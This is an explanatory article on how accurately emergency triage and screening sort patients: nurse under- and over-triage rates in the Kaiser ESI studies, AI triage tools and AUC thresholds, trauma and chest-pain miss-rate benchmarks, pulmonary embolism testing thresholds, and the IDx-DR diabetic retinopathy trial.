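The index leaves a lot to the nurse's judgement, especially in estimating how many resources the patient will need. Ten blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a CT scan count as two. Tablets, crutches and tetanus jabs count as none. For a 60-year-old with moderate stomach pain and normal vital signs, a nurse who expects blood tests and a scan will choose level 3, and one who expects only blood tests will choose level 4. If the patient's pulse were racing, the first nurse might move them up to level 2.

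The level then determines how long the patient waits. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* explains that patients at levels 1 and 2 get a room immediately, patients at level 3 often wait for hours, and patients at levels 4 and 5 go to a separate fast-track area. The difference between levels 2 and 3 therefore matters most for seriously ill patients.

### Five million visits in California

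Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. All belonged to Kaiser Permanente, a health system with detailed electronic records. The researchers worked out which triage level each patient should have been given from what happened later in the visit.

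Five emergency physicians and three nurses ranked treatments and outcomes by how critical they were. The top rank covered lifesaving measures within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, immediate admission to intensive care, and death in the department. The next rank covered the same events after the first hour, along with certain critical drugs and breathing support through a mask. The team then wrote rules for each triage level. A level 3 rating was under-triage if the patient later had any event from the top two ranks. A level 4 rating was also under-triage if the patient used more than one kind of resource or was admitted. A level 2 or 3 rating was over-triage if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource.

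By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate was three times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. The eight clinicians also checked 200 random records without seeing the computer's classifications, and they agreed with the computer 96% of the time. But they had written the rules, so this mostly shows that the computer applied them as intended.

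### Why 3.3% is not the miss rate

The 3.3% figure is a share of all visits, and most visitors weren't seriously ill. Among patients who needed treatment from the top two ranks, nurses gave 65.9% a level 1 or 2 and missed the other 34.1%, about ten times the 3.3% figure. Specificity, the share of other patients who weren't given a level 1 or 2, was 83.4%.

These percentages imply that about 3% of patients needed such treatment. For every 10,000 visits, the results would look roughly like this:

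| | Needed critical treatment | Did not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse chose level 1 or 2** | 205 | 1,610 | 1,815 |
| **Nurse chose level 3, 4 or 5** | 105 | 8,080 | 8,185 |
| **Total** | 310 | 9,690 | 10,000 |

About one in nine patients at the two urgent levels needed critical treatment, compared with one in 78 at the other levels. The 105 misses made up about 1% of visits. Most of the other under-triage errors were smaller, such as assigning level 4 to a patient who turned out to need both a blood test and an X-ray.

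The miss rate also depends on which triage levels count as a miss. Nurses chose too low a level for 60.9% of the most critically ill patients, those with a treatment or event from the top rank. But most of the under-triaged patients got level 2, which still meant a room immediately. Only 14.1% of the most critically ill got level 3 or lower, which meant a slower queue. A company could truthfully cite the 60.9% figure when advertising that its software beats nurses, but that would hide how few of these patients nurses left in the slower queues.

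The misses also vary in severity. Sax and colleagues mention stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a ventilator. But about a fifth of the more serious under-triage involved patients at level 3 who received concentrated glucose, the treatment for low blood sugar. More than half of these patients were taking insulin or another drug that lowers blood sugar. Low blood sugar can be dangerous, but it is quick to detect and treat. A single ratio of the harm from under-triage to the harm from over-triage therefore doesn't fit both these patients and the stroke patients well.

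All these nurses used version 4 of the index. Version 5 came out in 2023 with clearer wording and more guidance on recognising the sickest patients, so the rates may have changed since.

### Children

The results for children look much worse. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) applied similar rules to just over a million visits at the same 21 departments. Nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of visits, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports almost the same figures for about 75,000 mental and behavioural health visits (34.4%, 57.1% and 8.5%).

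If software only had to match this accuracy, it could be wrong about two children in three. But most of the errors are over-triage, and some don't look like mistakes. For example, a nurse may have good reason to give a feverish toddler higher priority, but under rules based on resources used, that counts as an error if the toddler recovers without any tests.

### What a wrong rating costs

Two later Kaiser studies come closest to measuring the harm from triage errors. *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same 5.3 million adult visits. Seriously ill patients whose urgency was rated too low waited 8 minutes longer for care than those rated correctly. Patients with minor problems whose urgency was rated too high waited 3 minutes longer than those rated correctly and spent 42 minutes longer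 in the department.

These differences are adjusted for patients' characteristics, but they may not be entirely due to triage. The under-triaged patients had more existing illnesses and took more high-risk drugs. An illness that is hard for a nurse to recognise is probably hard for a doctor to recognise too, so some of the delay might have happened anyway.

The extra 42 minutes matter more to other patients than to the person who stays longer. In the 2023 study, about 374,000 patients at levels 2 and 3 went home without using any resources. If each stayed 42 minutes longer than necessary, that added about 262,000 hours over five years, enough to keep a total of six treatment spaces across the 21 hospitals full for the whole period.

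An average delay of 8 minutes can understate the risk because it combines patients who could safely wait with patients who couldn't. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) found that nurses under-triaged 36.7% of 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions.

| Condition | Share given level 3 or lower | Extra delay for under-triaged patients |
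|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | 39.2% | 2.4 minutes to order a scan, 33.3 minutes to order blood-pressure drugs |
| Torn aorta (aortic dissection) | 30.4% | 8.9 minutes to order a scan, 17.6 minutes to order a beta-blocker |
| Major heart attack (STEMI) | 16.1% | Less than a minute to order a heart tracing or blood test |

Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta also spent 64 minutes longer in the department before going to surgery or another ward. According to studies the paper cites, tears in the part of the aorta nearest the heart kill 0.5% to 2% of patients per hour after symptoms begin. If under-triage delayed treatment by the full 64 minutes, it would cause about one extra death for every 50 to 200 under-triaged patients. This estimate is probably too high for the whole group, because some had tears further from the heart and some would have started treatment in the department.

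A wrong triage rating made almost no difference for heart attacks, because nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol to get a heart tracing quickly for anyone who might be having a heart attack. The typical time to order the tracing was under five minutes whatever the triage level. A department with this protocol could therefore tolerate more errors in rating heart attacks than one that relies on the triage level alone.

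Nurses also recheck people in the waiting room and can move someone up the queue, so a first error may last only a few minutes. The 34% miss rate covers only the initial rating, while the harm also depends on these later checks. If a hospital replaced the triage nurse with software and nobody watched the waiting room, the same miss rate could do much more harm.

### Sound decisions that count as errors

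The Kaiser rules measure nurses' accuracy using information that didn't exist when the nurses made their decisions. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully account for patients who deteriorate unexpectedly after triage.

The over-triage figure is even less reliable. Severe pain can justify level 2, but if tablets relieve it, the patient has used no resources and counts as over-triaged under the rules. The records also didn't reliably show simple procedures such as stitches, so the researchers didn't count them. As a result, a patient with a cut who got level 4 and had stitches could count as over-triaged.

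In the study of the three dangerous conditions, two researchers reviewed 50 records by hand. They agreed with the computer on more than 95% of the cases it had classified as under-triaged or correct, but on fewer than half of those it had classified as over-triaged. Some of the cases classified as over-triaged were heart-attack patients whom ambulance crews had already diagnosed. Nurses had rightly assigned them level 1, but they left the department too quickly to receive critical treatment there. Sax and colleagues dropped the over-triage category from that analysis.

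Errors can also go unrecorded. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* cites research showing that a higher triage level can lead doctors to order more tests. A patient with a minor problem who is mistakenly rated level 3 may have two kinds of test because of that rating, which makes the rating look correct.

That paper used a different reference standard at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. After each of 96,071 visits, the treating doctor chose the triage level the patient should have had, knowing how the visit had turned out. The researchers grouped the five levels into high, moderate and low urgency, and counted an error only if the nurse and doctor chose different groups. Nurses under-triaged about 9% of patients and over-triaged about 8%, whereas at Kaiser over-triage was nearly nine times as common as under-triage.

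The miss rates also differed. The Brazilian nurses failed to assign level 1 or 2 to at least 15% of the patients whom doctors later placed there, compared with 34% at Kaiser. Patients over 70 were more likely than young adults to be under-triaged in Porto Alegre, but less likely at Kaiser. Different patients and local habits may explain some of this, but the reference standards differ so much that neither miss rate can be applied to nurses in general.

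Nurses also disagree with one another. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The Brazilian paper cites values for the index from 0.46 (moderate agreement) to 0.91 (nearly perfect agreement). Whether software outperforms a nurse may therefore depend on the nurse, and a hospital would do better to measure how its own staff perform than to use a national average.

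### Which patients nurses rate too low

At Kaiser, Black adults were 18.5% more likely than White adults to be under-triaged, after adjusting for age, illness, vital signs and other differences. They were also 4.6% more likely to be over-triaged. The risk of under-triage was 30% higher for people who took insulin or similar drugs and 37% higher for people who had recently been in intensive care. Among children, under-triage was more common for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

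Records can't fully show whether nurses treat similar patients differently, because patients from different groups may arrive with different illnesses. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) used actors to avoid this problem. The researchers filmed each of four cases with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and randomly assigned nurses to watch one version of each case. The correct triage level for each case came from the index's handbook. Nurses under-triaged White actors 18% of the time, Black actors 22% and Hispanic actors 24%.

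Only 191 of the 805 invited nurses took part, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance. After adjustment, the odds of under-triage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White ones, which is barely statistically significant (confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82). The difference between Black and White actors was not significant. The study of children's mental health visits found under-triage rates between 8.1% and 8.5% for Hispanic, Black and White patients. The rate was higher for families who preferred Spanish (10.4%) than for those who preferred English (8.3%).

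The filmed cases are also a check on the baseline, because the correct triage level didn't depend on what any doctor later ordered. Nurses still under-triaged about one patient in five.

A triage program could have the same overall miss rate as nurses and still miss more emergencies than they do in one group of patients. A hospital would therefore have to compare miss rates within each group.

### Software at the triage desk

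Some hospitals already use software to advise triage nurses. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai, where a program recommends a triage level based on the patient's vital signs and main complaint. The nurses had used it for at least three months by the summer of 2025.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool at three American departments. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and mode of arrival to estimate the risk of critical illness (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the risk of critical illness or emergency surgery is above a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the risk of admission to choose among levels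 3, 4 and 5. The nurse can ignore the recommendation, which comes with a short explanation.

The three departments introduced the tool at different times between 2021 and 2023. From the 180 days before its introduction to the 180 days after, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Visits rose 9.6%. The typical stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. Some of the researchers worked for the tool's maker. Because the study compared each department with its own past, other changes over the same period could still explain some of the difference.

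Moving patients to lower triage levels is an improvement if nurses had been over-triaging them, as the Kaiser results suggest nurses often do. But the software could also be under-triaging patients whom nurses had placed correctly. Shorter stays don't show which happened, because a patient wrongly sent to the fast track may leave quickly too.

The same study shows how uncertain the saving in the replacement condition can be. Levin and colleagues calculated the most a crowded hospital could pay, without losing money, for a tool that made it 5% more efficient. It could pay $66.02 per visit if most staff and building costs stayed the same when more patients came, but $4.69 if every extra visit cost as much as the average one. A fourteenfold difference in the saving would change the permitted miss rate considerably. Neither figure includes the wages saved by replacing a nurse with software.

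In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, software and nurses both predicted which patients the hospital would admit. The software's sensitivity was 70.8%, against 64.8% for the nurses, and its accuracy was 85.4%, against 81.6%. If both sets of figures come from the same visits, the software's specificity was about 89%, against the nurses' 85.7%. It would then have done better on both kinds of error, so preferring it would not depend on how much worse one kind is than the other. Adding the nurses' predictions to the software's did not improve on the software alone. But needing a hospital bed is different from needing urgent care. A patient with a broken hip will be admitted but can often wait an hour, while someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day.

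### Why AUC cannot choose a threshold

Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Four tested how well software identified adults who would become critically ill or deteriorate, and their pooled area under the curve (AUC) was 0.874. In four studies that compared software directly with conventional triage, the software's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

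AUC measures how well a program ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen critically ill patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who isn't critically ill. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every critically ill patient above everyone else would give an AUC of 1. AUC summarises performance at every possible threshold, so a hospital can't tell from it where to set the threshold or how many patients the program would miss there.

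Suppose a program has an AUC of 0.874, and that the scores of critically ill patients and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width. In 10,000 visits with 310 critically ill patients, as at Kaiser, it could produce any of these results:

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Missed patients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 11% | 105 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 37% | 31 | 3,560 |
| 98% | 67% | 6 | 6,470 |

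Raising sensitivity from 66% to 90% prevents about 74 misses and adds about 2,460 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least as bad as 33 false alarms. Raising it further to 98% is worthwhile only if a miss is as bad as nearly 120 false alarms. The AUC is the same in every row, so which row is best depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The pooled figure also doesn't show how much performance varies between hospitals. Ashour and colleagues estimate that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. They found that few studies had tested the software at other hospitals, and that many didn't adequately report whether predicted risks matched actual ones. The AUC can't show whether they match, because it depends only on how the software ranks patients by risk.

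The review estimates that triage with AI support would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even in the least favourable combination, 12 fewer misses and 120 more false alarms, AI support would reduce overall harm if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, as many people probably think it is. But these figures come from a model with an assumed prevalence and threshold, and have not been observed in any hospital.

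### When the nurse is still there

When software advises a triage nurse, the results measure the performance of the two together. If the software rates a patient with septic shock at level 4 and the nurse overrules it, the hospital's records show a correct decision. If the nurse accepts a wrong rating that they would not have given alone, the records show an error that the software caused with the nurse's agreement. The pair's miss rate could be higher or lower than that of the software alone.

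Removing the nurse could also worsen the information the software receives. The American tool relies on vital signs and a main complaint, which triage staff usually collect. A nurse who hears "I feel a bit off" can ask another question and discover chest pain. A patient typing into a screen may never mention the pain, and the software would then receive different data from what it had in the tests.

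A hospital could learn more by recording the software's rating, hiding it until the nurse has decided, and then comparing both ratings with what happened to the patient. The most informative cases would be those the software rated level 4 or 5 and the nurse rated level 1 or 2. If many of those patients needed critical treatment, the nurse was preventing misses that the software would make alone.

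## Trauma and chest pain: miss rates that medicine already accepts

Medicine had acceptable miss rates long before anyone proposed using software for triage. The limit for injured patients comes from a committee of surgeons, the one for chest pain from a survey of clinicians, and the one for blood clots in the lung from a calculation.

### Which hospital for an injured patient

An ambulance crew can take an injured person to the nearest hospital or drive past it to a trauma centre, which specialises in severe injuries. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found severely injured patients are 30% less likely to die within 48 hours if they go straight to a trauma centre. But the crew has to identify these patients quickly and without a scanner, and most injured people don't need a trauma centre.

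The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage below 5%. It tolerates far more over-triage, up to 25–35% according to *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, or up to 50% according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems*. The Dutch Health Care Institute allows 10% under-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets either under-triage limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

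### What the 5% is a percentage of

*Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients* describes two definitions of under-triage. Swedish guidelines divide the missed patients by all severely injured patients, which gives the miss rate. The American College of Surgeons divides them by all patients who did not get the highest level of response, most of whom had minor injuries.

The same result can pass or fail depending on this choice. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, Swedish hospitals failed to call the full trauma team for 50 of 93 severely injured patients. *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* describes a Norwegian hospital that missed 10 of 95. Both studies concern the team that meets patients at the hospital, not where the ambulance takes them, but the same two calculations can be done for Ontario,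 where Tillmann and colleagues studied the first hospital that patients reached.

| | Severely injured patients missed | Share of all severely injured | Share of all who got the lesser response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, older criteria | 50 | 53.8% | 4.8% |
| Norwegian hospital | 10 | 10.5% | 0.03% |
| Ontario | 23,597 | 63.5% | 10.4% |

By the American definition, the Swedish hospitals met the 5% target while missing more than half of their severely injured patients. The Norwegian hospital could have met the target without ever calling its trauma team, because only 0.3% of its 30,444 patients were severely injured. A buyer would therefore learn very little from a company's claim that its triage software met the surgeons' standard.

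The over-triage rate also depends on which patients are used as the denominator. In Ontario, 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to a trauma centre, but these patients made up 52.9% of all those who arrived at one.

### How ambulance crews perform

The Ontario study covered 281,268 injured adults over 11 years, and 63.5% of the severely injured went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Crews did not cause all of these misses. Some patients probably made their own way to hospital, and a tenth of Ontario's population has no ready access to a trauma centre.

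Results elsewhere vary widely. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9%. It also cites a Dutch study with 10.9% under-triage and 39.5% over-triage, and an American study in which the national field criteria had a miss rate of about 14% and a false-alarm rate of about 31%.

Crews and hospitals miss older people more often. In the Swedish study, the risk of under-triage was higher from the age of 60. Under the older criteria, people who fell from a low height made up 14% of patients but 36% of the misses (18 of 50). New national criteria didn't help these patients, who then made up 12% of the total and 46% of the misses. One possible reason, suggested by the Swiss study of transfers between hospitals, is that an elderly patient's level of consciousness is harder to score. The written criteria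 also give more weight to dramatic accidents. Ontario's 2015 rules list a fall of six metres or more as a reason to take a patient to a trauma centre. They advise a lower threshold for people over 55, but don't mention older people who fall at ground level.

Those rules cut under-triage by 15% when they took effect, after adjustment for changes in the patients. Under-triage then rose by 2.4% a year, fast enough to cancel the gain in about seven years. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that paramedics gradually went back to judging by who looked badly hurt. Software would keep applying the criteria it was given, which is an advantage if they are good, but it would also repeat their flaws, including their tendency to under-triage elderly people.

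### A limit for chest pain, taken from a survey

Some heart attacks don't show in the first tests, so a doctor who sends home chest pain patients with normal results will occasionally miss one. *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event* (Than, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) surveyed clinicians about how often such misses would be tolerable. A major adverse cardiac event usually means death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen a blocked artery, here within 30 days. *Diagnostic Performance of Serial High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Measurements in the Emergency Setting* (Kavsak, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021) traces the field's usual benchmark to this survey. The benchmark is a miss rate of at most 1% and a sensitivity of at least 99%.

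Opinions vary widely around that 1%. In *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021) asked 509 people at a 2018 emergency medicine conference the survey's final question. 47% would accept a risk of only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and 29% would accept 1% to 2%. Among the 19 who worked in urgent care, seven chose one in 10,000 and one chose one in 50. By the threshold formula, those seven treat a missed event as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, while the one who chose one in 50 treats it as 49 times as bad.

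Later in 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians issued a policy stating that most patients and clinicians would accept a miss rate of 1% to 2%. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, repeated the question at the 2021 conference. Only 31% of the 126 respondents accepted 1% to 2%, and half still wanted 0.1% or less. Samuels and colleagues describe the results of both conference surveys as similar to Than's. The respondents were attendees who volunteered, and they may have had different events in mind, since "major adverse cardiac event" covers both death and a planned procedure on an artery, which is much less serious.

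The doctors' answers may also reflect their own risk of being sued, as well as the harm to the patient, because missed heart attacks lead to more malpractice claims in the United States than any other condition. Weinstock and colleagues point out that hospital admission is dangerous too, citing an estimate that one in 164 admitted patients suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death. People with low-risk chest pain are healthier than most inpatients. But even if every missed cardiac event were fatal and admission prevented them all, admitting a patient with a 0.1% cardiac risk would be safer than sending them home only if their risk from admission were less than a sixth of that average.

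### Building a blood test to meet the limit

Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Older tests could detect it reliably only after several hours, so patients had to wait. Newer tests measure tiny amounts, which lets a hospital rule out a heart attack in some patients after one sample and in others after a second sample an hour or so later.

Some designers fixed the safety limit first, then looked for the cutoff that would clear the most people. *Risk Stratification Using High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin T in Patients* (Chapman, Sandeman and colleagues, 2020) describes choosing the highest troponin level at which 99.5% of the patients below it would have no heart attack or cardiac death within 30 days. That level was 5 nanograms per litre. Two-thirds of patients fell below it, and fewer than one in 200 of the patients were misclassified. A designer of triage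 software could set its threshold in the same way.

The European Society of Cardiology's one-hour pathway sorts patients into three groups by the level of troponin in their blood. A very low first level, or a low one that barely changes in an hour, rules out a heart attack. A high level or a sharp rise rules one in. Everyone else, about a quarter of patients in several early studies, stays for observation and more tests. The pathway can be safe partly because it does not try to classify these patients right away. Triage software does the same when it passes doubtful cases to a clinician.

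The benchmark's 1% limit applies to the patients a pathway clears, while its 99% requirement applies to the patients who have a heart attack or die. Kavsak and colleagues tested three pathways on stored results from hospitals in Hamilton, Canada. In a group of 935 patients with suspected heart trouble, the best pathway would have missed two of 146 heart attacks and deaths, a sensitivity of 98.6%, which fails the 99% test. It would have passed the 1% test, because the two misses were 0.6% of the 336 people it cleared. *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues, 2026) lists a much larger study in which a single reading cleared two-thirds of 132,021 patients and was right about 99.6% of them, but missed 4.2% of the heart attacks and deaths, or about 320 people.

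The same confusion probably explains an old dispute over how often doctors miss heart attacks. Weinstock and colleagues object that the familiar figure of 2% comes from a study that found 19 misses among 10,689 patients, or less than 0.2%. Nineteen misses would be 2% of about 950 heart attacks, a plausible number among 10,689 patients, so both figures may be right, the first as a share of heart attacks and the second as a share of all patients.

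A cutoff that meets the limit in one place can fail in another. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin I and Clinical Risk Scores in Patients* found that the High-STEACS pathway missed fewer than one in 400 patients tested. In the larger of the two Hamilton groups, it would have missed about one in 50. That group included people without typical heart symptoms, and the researchers counted deaths from any cause, some of which no heart test could have predicted. The European one-hour pathway had a pooled sensitivity of 99.1% across mostly observational studies, but 96.6% in the only randomised trial of its use. That trial had few events, so the true figure could be between 88.3% and 99.6%.

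### A limit for lung clots, derived from harms

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that lodges in the arteries of the lung and can kill suddenly. Doctors usually look for one with a blood test called D-dimer, followed by a CT scan if the result is high. In *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004), the emergency physician Jeffrey Kline and colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate that testing does more good than harm only when the probability of a clot is above 1.8%, which later work rounds to 2%.

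The calculation balances two quantities. If the chance of a clot is p, the expected gain from testing is

p × share of clots found × benefit of treatment

The expected harm has two parts. The scan carries a small risk for everyone, from radiation and from the dye injected to make the arteries visible. Some people without a clot also get a false positive result and take blood-thinning drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. Together these come to

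risk of the tests + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × risk of treatment

Setting the gain equal to the harm gives

threshold = (false-positive rate × risk of treatment + risk of the tests) ÷ (false-positive rate × risk of treatment + share of clots found × benefit of treatment)

EP Monthly's *The Mathematics of Syncope* works through an example for older people admitted to hospital after fainting. It assumes that the tests find 85% of clots and give false positives in 10% of people without one. It puts the risk of major bleeding from treatment at 1.2% and the risk from the tests at 0.003%. The harm therefore comes almost entirely from treating people who have no clot. The benefit of treatment is the reduction in a patient's risk of death, and the threshold depends heavily on it:

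| Deaths prevented per 100 patients treated for a clot | Test when the chance of a clot is above |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1.4% |

With these inputs, Kline's 1.8% holds only if treatment saves about eight patients in 100. Nobody knows whether it does, because the only randomised trial of treatment against no treatment was small and dates from 1960, and modern scans find many minor clots that might never have done harm. Lessler, Isserman and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, built a separate model and arrived at 1.4%, but warned that there was little evidence for the five inputs that mattered most.

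The threshold should also differ between patients. Kline's slides, *Pulmonary embolism* (2021), call 2% a "mathematical and ethical point of equipoise", but cite 35 cancers for every 10,000 of these scans in women under 40. Older people have less time to develop cancer from the radiation, so a young woman's threshold should be higher than theirs, all else being equal.

Kline's team then wrote eight yes-or-no questions to identify patients below the threshold, covering age, pulse, blood oxygen, coughing blood, leg swelling, hormone use, recent surgery or injury, and earlier clots. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008) tested them on 8,138 patients at 13 emergency departments. For 1,666 patients, doctors had little suspicion of a clot and answered no to all eight questions. Within 45 days, 15 of these patients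 had a clot and one more had died, a combined rate of 1.0% (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 1.6%). *Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria Reduces the Need for CT Pulmonary Angiography* (Slawson, 2018) summarises a later randomised trial in which 13% of patients had a scan when doctors used the questions and 23% when they didn't. Doctors who used the questions missed one clot.

### Calculated, surveyed and conventional limits

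For chest pain, the calculated limit is higher than the surveyed limits. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* applied Pauker and Kassirer's method to suspected heart attacks and unstable angina and found a threshold of 2.0%. That is twice the 1% benchmark and at least 20 times the risk that about half of the conference respondents would accept.

The calculation can be wrong, because it leaves out anything its designers didn't count, such as a patient's dread of being sent home with a heart attack. But a critic can change any input they dispute and see how far the answer moves. A survey answer combines the patient's risk, the doctor's fear of a lawsuit and a vague sense of what one in 1,000 means, and nobody can separate them afterwards. The surgeons' 5% is even harder to challenge, because it doesn't show how many needless trips to a trauma centre they would accept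 to avoid missing one patient.

### Should software meet the target or match the humans?

In trauma, the stated target is much stricter than what crews achieve. Suppose crews in a region take 40% of severely injured patients to the wrong hospital, and software would send 20% there with no more false alarms. If the region waited for software that got only 5% wrong, 200 more of every 1,000 severely injured patients would go to the wrong hospital in the meantime. No health service suspends its paramedics for missing the target, and patients don't benefit from a rule that rejects software that makes fewer errors than crews do.

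One argument for requiring software to meet the target, rather than just match crews, is that if crews routinely overlook elderly people who have fallen, the software could go on overlooking them with official approval. Achieved performance is also a poor standard because it ranges from 1% to 71.9%, so a vendor could pick a weak service to beat. And once a regulator has accepted the current miss rate, there is less pressure to improve it.

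For chest pain, by contrast, some services already do better than the stated limit of 1%. Weinstock and colleagues cite a study of 8,474 patients in which 0.4% of those rated low-risk had a heart attack or died within 30 days. If software replaced that pathway and missed 0.9%, it would meet the limit but more than double the number of missed patients.

The existing service's actual performance is therefore a better standard than the target for deciding whether to switch, because each patient will get either that service or the software. The target is still useful for judging whether either is good enough to keep, and for services where nobody has measured how well people triage.

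Both standards also rely on clinical judgment that autonomous software would have to replace. Kline's eight questions apply only after a doctor has judged a clot unlikely, and the 2008 study included only patients whose doctors had suspected a clot enough to order a test. The troponin pathways require a clinician to weigh the patient's symptoms and heart tracing alongside the blood result. We can't assume that a program that asked the eight questions of everyone who reported chest pain would miss only 1%.

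## Diabetic eye screening: the first diagnostic system allowed to work without a doctor

Surgeons and emergency doctors set the limits for trauma, chest pain and lung clots on the assumption that a clinician would be involved. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. To do so, the FDA had to decide how often software could be wrong with no clinician checking it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) that IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

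Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes are supposed to have their eyes examined every year.

### Refer now, or screen again in 12 months

A member of a family doctor's staff takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks whether they are clear enough and prompts the staff member to retake them if they aren't. After three failed attempts, it recommends drops to widen the pupils. Once it has good photographs, it gives a result within seconds. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends that the doctor refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends screening again in a year, according to BioCentury's *AI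 diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*.

"More than mild" is a cutoff on a standard severity scale. It covers moderate and severe damage, and swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina.

### The trial

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that made the software and paid for the trial. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from seeing the results until the end.

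Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. Professional photographers then widened each patient's pupils, took three-dimensional photographs of a much larger area of retina, and scanned the macula. Three experts at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these professional images by majority vote, without seeing the software's result. This was a more demanding reference standard than in an earlier laboratory test, where the experts graded the same photographs as the software. An almost identical version of the software caught 97% of cases in that test.

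For 819 people, the trial had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading centre:

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refer** | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| **Screen again in 12 months** | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| **Total** | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Abràmoff and colleagues estimated the software's sensitivity at 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity at 90.7%. They corrected the specificity for a change midway through recruitment, when they sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Among people whose result was to come back in a year, about one in 23 had disease that called for a referral. At a prevalence of 12%, roughly half that in the trial, the proportion would be about one in 53.

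### What the 85% endpoint meant

The company had discussed endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA, and the paper reports that the software exceeded both. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

The trial could still succeed because it only had to reject the null hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. The 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, which the investigators used to calculate how many people they needed. The lower ends of the two intervals, 81.8% for sensitivity and 88.3% for specificity, were above the null values. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the software catches more than three-quarters of cases, but much weaker evidence that it catches more than 85%. With the same observed sensitivity, showing that the true figure exceeded 85%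 would have taken nearly 900 people with the disease instead of 198.

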